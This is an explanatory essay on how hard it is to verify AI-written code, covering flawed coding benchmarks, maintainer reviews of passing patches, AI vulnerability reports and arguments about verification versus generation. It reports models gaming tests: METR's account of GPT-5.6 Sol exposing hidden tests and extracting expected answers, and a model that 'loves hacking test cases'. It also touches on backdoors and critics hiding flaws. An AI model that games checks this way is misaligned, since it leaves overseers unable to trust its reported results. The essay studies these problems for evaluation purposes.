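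The top score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, and models may have remembered or copied the solutions to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

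OpenAI has an interest in these results, since flawed tests excuse its models' failures, but a separate audit gives them some support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an individual programmer, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's two counts are about 23% and 25%, excluding tasks that its reviewers flagged mainly because their tests checked too little.

### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

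For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, were not told which patches came from AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency.

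To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed with the original decisions mostly about finishing touches. METR treats the 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. On that scale, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did.

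The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, which tests don't usually check. In other cases they said the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code. If they were right, the tests had missed real faults. But the maintainers may sometimes have been wrong, because they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

METR doesn't conclude that AI models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers can revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

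### When the model cheats on the test

People who rely on tests assume that the code was written to solve the problem, but a model may search for a way to pass the tests without solving it. This badly affected METR's (2026) attempt in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

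METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to expose the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's estimate is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, which is its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remains on the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

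The most favorable estimate is about 24 times the least favorable, although both use the same answers from the same model. Knowing that the model passed a test isn't enough to tell which estimate is right, because someone has to examine how it passed. Even the lowest estimate is too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

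### AI reviewers and false reports

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, concludes that the best AI systems now find bugs better than earlier automatic tools. It also warns that AI-written tests can look adequate but miss real faults, though some of its evidence for this comes from companies that sell code-review and security products.

AI has found faults in code that people had already tested heavily. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic has an interest in making such claims, but anyone who has an input that triggers a vulnerability can check it, as with the memory fault that an AI agent exposed in Lean's runtime.

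Many AI reports come with no such evidence. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised many issues that the people had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. The issues concerned code quality rather than security, so the figure doesn't show how often AI reports of vulnerabilities are false.

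Checking false security reports has been a serious burden for the developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. At the end of January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, after receiving many poor ones, often written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that fewer than one in 20 of the reports from 2025 had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. If each report takes half an hour to assess, finding one real vulnerability takes more than ten hours of work. Yet in late 2025 the developers had also fixed dozens of genuine bugs that a security researcher found with AI tools.

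A maintainer can confirm a real fault in minutes if the report includes an input that triggers it. A false report can take much longer to dismiss, because the maintainer has to show that no input triggers the supposed fault. Maintainers can shift this work to the sender by rejecting any report without a demonstration, but they then risk missing real faults that are hard to demonstrate, such as those that depend on timing.

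### Confirming faults and ruling out others

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers also saved little time by starting from someone else's findings. Each developer reviewed programs in up to three ways: without help, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from a complete list of the planted faults. The researchers had written this list but told the developers that it came from an AI.

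| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reviewer's average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 found 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started from its reviews found few of the rest. They mostly looked at the lines GPT-4 had commented on. The researchers therefore recommend that people review the code themselves before they see an AI's review. Current models are much stronger and would probably find more of the faults, but a reviewer who relies on them could be just as likely to overlook whatever they miss.

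The complete list doesn't depend on how good the AI is. It contained only four faults on average, and the developers accepted almost all of them, but they took no less time than developers without help. The experiment was small, and the differences in time are not statistically significant. The developers with the list spent about 17 of their 57 minutes reading and writing comments. They spent much of the rest studying the code, because nothing in the list showed that it was complete.

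## Whether code is the easy case for checking

AI researchers often treat code as one of the easiest kinds of work to check, even though reviewers miss many faults. This is partly because a researcher training an AI model has to score thousands of attempts, and a few wrong scores may do little harm, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether one program is ready to use.

### Tests as training rewards

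Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). One of his examples is Instagram, because a team of engineers needs many years to write the code for such a website, but any layperson can quickly check whether the site works.

Opening a website tests only what a visitor can see. The visitor can tell that photos load, but not whether the site shows private photos to strangers or loses one upload in a million. Wei himself says that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and that some ideas, such as a new diet, take far longer to check than to propose.

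His main point about code is that preparation makes it easier to check. Reading a program for correctness is tedious, but anyone who has tests with "ample coverage" can check it quickly. Suppose the tests take ten hours to write and one second to run. Checking a single program then takes ten hours, but checking 10,000 programs for the same task averages less than five seconds per program, including the time spent writing the tests.

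This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward is for passing tests, nobody has to read the programs. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast, many can run at once, their results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved them. But he says that benchmarks without the first four features would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare them with.

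When a task is hard, passing the tests may be only weak evidence that a program is correct. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, 1% of them are correct, and the tests wrongly pass 1% of the rest. Training then rewards 100 correct programs and 99 faulty ones. Training can also teach a model to look for gaps in the tests. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases".

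### Evaluation and generation

Leike, then at OpenAI, made a broader claim in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research, so AI systems could do most of that research while people concentrated on evaluating it.

His evidence ranges from the P versus NP conjecture to sport, where spectators can tell who is winning even if they can't play well. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and even perfect agreement would not show that the accepted papers were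 right.

Leike also gives exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours. He warns that work may be much harder to evaluate if its author wants to deceive the evaluator. Someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and an evaluator who doesn't know this could approve training code that plants one. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he made the claim only "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

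### The halting example

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short forum post, gives a counterexample to the idea that checking is always easier. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" will do, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. According to the post, people believe checking is easier because they think about problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition.

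Some commenters objected that the post changes the meaning of "generation". In P versus NP, generation means answering a given question. One commenter pointed out that checking an answer can then never be harder than finding it, because the checker can always work out the answer from scratch. In Cousot and colleagues' model, an analyser can serve as a verifier for the same reason. In the halting example, generation means making something that has a given property. But people who ask for software are asking for that, so the example is relevant to code even if it has no bearing on P versus NP.

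Another objection was that customers can refuse anything that is hard to check. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall would need very precise instruments to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but could ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Many websites take this approach with HTML, the language of web pages. It is hard to verify that HTML is harmless, so they make users write in a simpler format.

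Rejecting unclear code protects well against carelessness but less reliably against deception, because a dishonest author will look for a harmful program that seems clearly harmless.

### Confirming a reported flaw

One commenter responded to this worry by arguing that other AI systems can act as critics. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but it is "quite easy to verify a correct claim" that it has one. People who delegate programming to AI would then only need to confirm the flaws that the critics report.

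A flaw in code is often easy to confirm once someone finds it, because an input that makes the program fail proves the flaw exists. In one discussion, a participant suggested that some flaws might be hard to confirm even after someone points them out, and that people would seldom notice such cases. The reply cited an underhanded C competition, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. Laypeople could recognize these tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. If people can't follow the explanation, whoever found the flaw can demonstrate it with a working attack on the program.

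Demonstrations don't settle every claim, though. In one case from *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, Claude reported that a program called htmltree could follow a symlink (a file that points to another file) despite a check called `-f`. The demonstration worked, but Claude had assumed that the check was there to prevent this. The program's manual says only that `-f` tests whether something is a plain file. Whether the behavior was a flaw depended on the check's purpose, which running the program couldn't show. In *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept*, Seth Larson describes another pattern he often sees. The vulnerability is in the demonstration code, but the reporter blames the project because the demonstration also uses the project's code.

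AI critics also have to find the flaws and report them. Suppose 30% of programs have a serious flaw, and a critic that never raises false alarms reports such flaws 80% of the time. If the critic reports nothing, the chance that the program has a flaw falls from 30% to about 8%. If a second, equally accurate critic that misses flaws independently also reports nothing, the chance falls to under 2%. A copy of the first critic would probably miss the same flaws and add little. If a critic has learned to hide flaws, the lack of a report may not be evidence that the program is free of them.

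So a critic's silence can be useful evidence that no flaws remain, but it isn't proof. A participant in the halting discussion asked how fixing one reported flaw after another could ever justify trusting an AI that says none are left. The security researcher Cormac Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but never that it is secure. In an IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, he adds that if he calls something insecure, nobody can ever prove him wrong. People may therefore be unable to confirm or dismiss a critic's warning if the critic doesn't demonstrate an attack.

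### Making the author supply a proof

A proof can rule out flaws that observation can't, as long as the specification covers them and the proof's assumptions hold. Another commenter argued that the halting example is flawed because the program's author offers no support for the claim that it halts. If authors must supply a proof, and recipients send back any proof that is too hard to check, checking is easy more or less by definition.

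Requiring authors to prove their programs correct is a stronger answer than relying on critics, because an accepted proof is a certificate. The requirement is often reasonable, since a person who writes a program that halts usually knows why it does. But recipients must then reject correct programs whose authors can't prove them correct.

At present that would exclude most software. In a discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026), one participant expects that ordinary users who have AI write their programs will keep using Python and TypeScript for the foreseeable future. Someone would then have to bring the code into a proof system, which requires a formal description of what programs in those languages do.

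### Four kinds of software

The five premises behind the argument that code is easy to check hold for some software much better than for other software. In this table, a global network update is a change that reaches a company's machines worldwide, such as a new data file:

| Premise | Sorting routine | Compiler | Payment service | Global network update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program is a complete text | Yes | Yes, but a long one | Partly: it relies on code that banks run | Partly: the change may be short, but its effect depends on the systems it reaches |
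| 2. Correctness is a definite property | Yes | Mostly: language standards leave some behavior open | For some requirements, such as never charging twice | Mostly |
| 3. Anyone can run it cheaply | Yes | Yes | Only with pretend payments | Only on test copies or a few machines |
| 4. The criterion matches what people want | Nearly | Mostly | Often not | Mostly |
| 5. What people check is what will run | Nearly | Mostly | Partly | Often not |

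The argument works well for a sorting routine. Its specification fits in a sentence or two, and a machine-checked proof can supply the missing certificate. The remaining doubts are about details such as how to order equal items, and about whether the compiler and the chip work correctly.

A compiler is far larger but keeps most of these advantages. Testers can compare the results of several compilers automatically, and CompCert shows that proofs are feasible for the central stages. A tool can also check one translation at a time, as the seL4 team's does, which is easier than proving that a compiler always works. Checking one translation is enough for someone who wants to compile one program, just as multiplying the proposed factors is enough for someone who wants to factor one number.

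The main difficulty in checking a payment service is deciding what counts as correct. The security consultancy SRLabs writes that security problems concentrate where systems enforce policy, including code that moves money or handles approvals, and that code that only looks correct is dangerous there. Some rules are easy to state precisely, such as that moving money between two accounts should not change their total. Others, such as when a customer deserves a refund, depend on laws and company policies that change. Tests can show how the service handles a lost reply from a simulated bank, but the real bank's system may behave differently.

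Deciding what counts as correct is less of a problem for a global network update, because almost everyone wants the network to keep working. But even if the change is only a few lines long, engineers can't rehearse it on the whole network, and some machines may have data or traffic that no test included. They therefore rely heavily on releasing updates in stages and reversing the bad ones. A more realistic test environment would probably help more with the network update, while a more precise specification would probably help more with the payment service.

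### From code to plans

Most software is harder to check than a factorization or a formal proof, which both have an exact text, an accepted criterion and a check that anyone can repeat. John D. Cook (2024) suggests in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that unreliable AI can be acceptable for problems where checking an answer is far easier than generating one.

Most code has more of these advantages than plans for the real world, such as a tax reform or a new dam, but it is harder to check in other respects. The difficulty of checking code therefore doesn't show that plans must be even harder to check.

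The inference holds best for the criterion, because people often disagree about what a plan should achieve. That disagreement also makes it harder to train AI to plan well. In January 2026 Leike reported that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", despite working on them for much of 2025. He expects researchers to get around some of the difficulty by finding measurable versions of the tasks or by repeatedly refining written scoring rules. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models as barely trying on conceptual and writing tasks that programs can't grade. This is one observer's impression, but it is what we would expect from Wei's law.

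Another advantage of code is that it is easy to rerun. A critic who finds a flaw in a program can usually demonstrate it, but a critic who predicts that a tax reform will drive employers abroad can't run the reform to prove it. Confirming reported flaws is therefore a much less useful way to check plans.

Code can lose this advantage too, because nobody can safely run code that might be malicious before reviewing it. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

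One commenter on the halting post compared the claim that a plan contains no dangerous hidden message to problems in coNP. As with the claim that a program has no bugs, the checker must show that something is absent, and reading the plan may not be enough. The commenter thought that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world could be harder still. The answer depends on how other people might respond and what the planner could do after each response.

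Code is also usually easier to roll back. Engineers can often restore an earlier version within minutes, while a city can't easily remove a dam. But a city can restore an old bus timetable, and a trading firm may be unable to undo a faulty program's trades.

The exactness of code is only partly an advantage for checking. A plan leaves many details to the people who carry it out, so nobody can check those details beforehand. But those people can also notice mistakes in the plan. A cashier who reads that large orders get a 150% discount will probably ask the owner about it, whereas the shop's program will calculate a negative price.

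Code can be harder to check than a physical design. Many physical designs have the continuity that Parnas described, but code lacks it and so usually has no safety margin. Plans that depend on people's behavior can lack continuity too, because that behavior can change abruptly, as when worried customers all try to withdraw their money from a bank.

How hard something is to check also depends on the standard of evidence. Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, but governments approve plans on far weaker evidence. So even if code is hard to check by the aviation standard, that doesn't show that a plan is hard to check by an ordinary one.

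The missile-defence software that Parnas criticized had the disadvantages of both code and plans. Its programmers would have had to make assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle. They could not have tested it under realistic conditions, and the war would have been too short for repairs. Parnas contrasted this with ordinary military software, which programmers keep correcting after it enters service. Helicopters carried programmers to Navy ships, and trucks that held computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He thought that software becomes reliable only through such changes. Programmers could not have corrected the missile-defence software this way, so it would have been harder to check than many plans, such as a new bus timetable that a city can try for a month.
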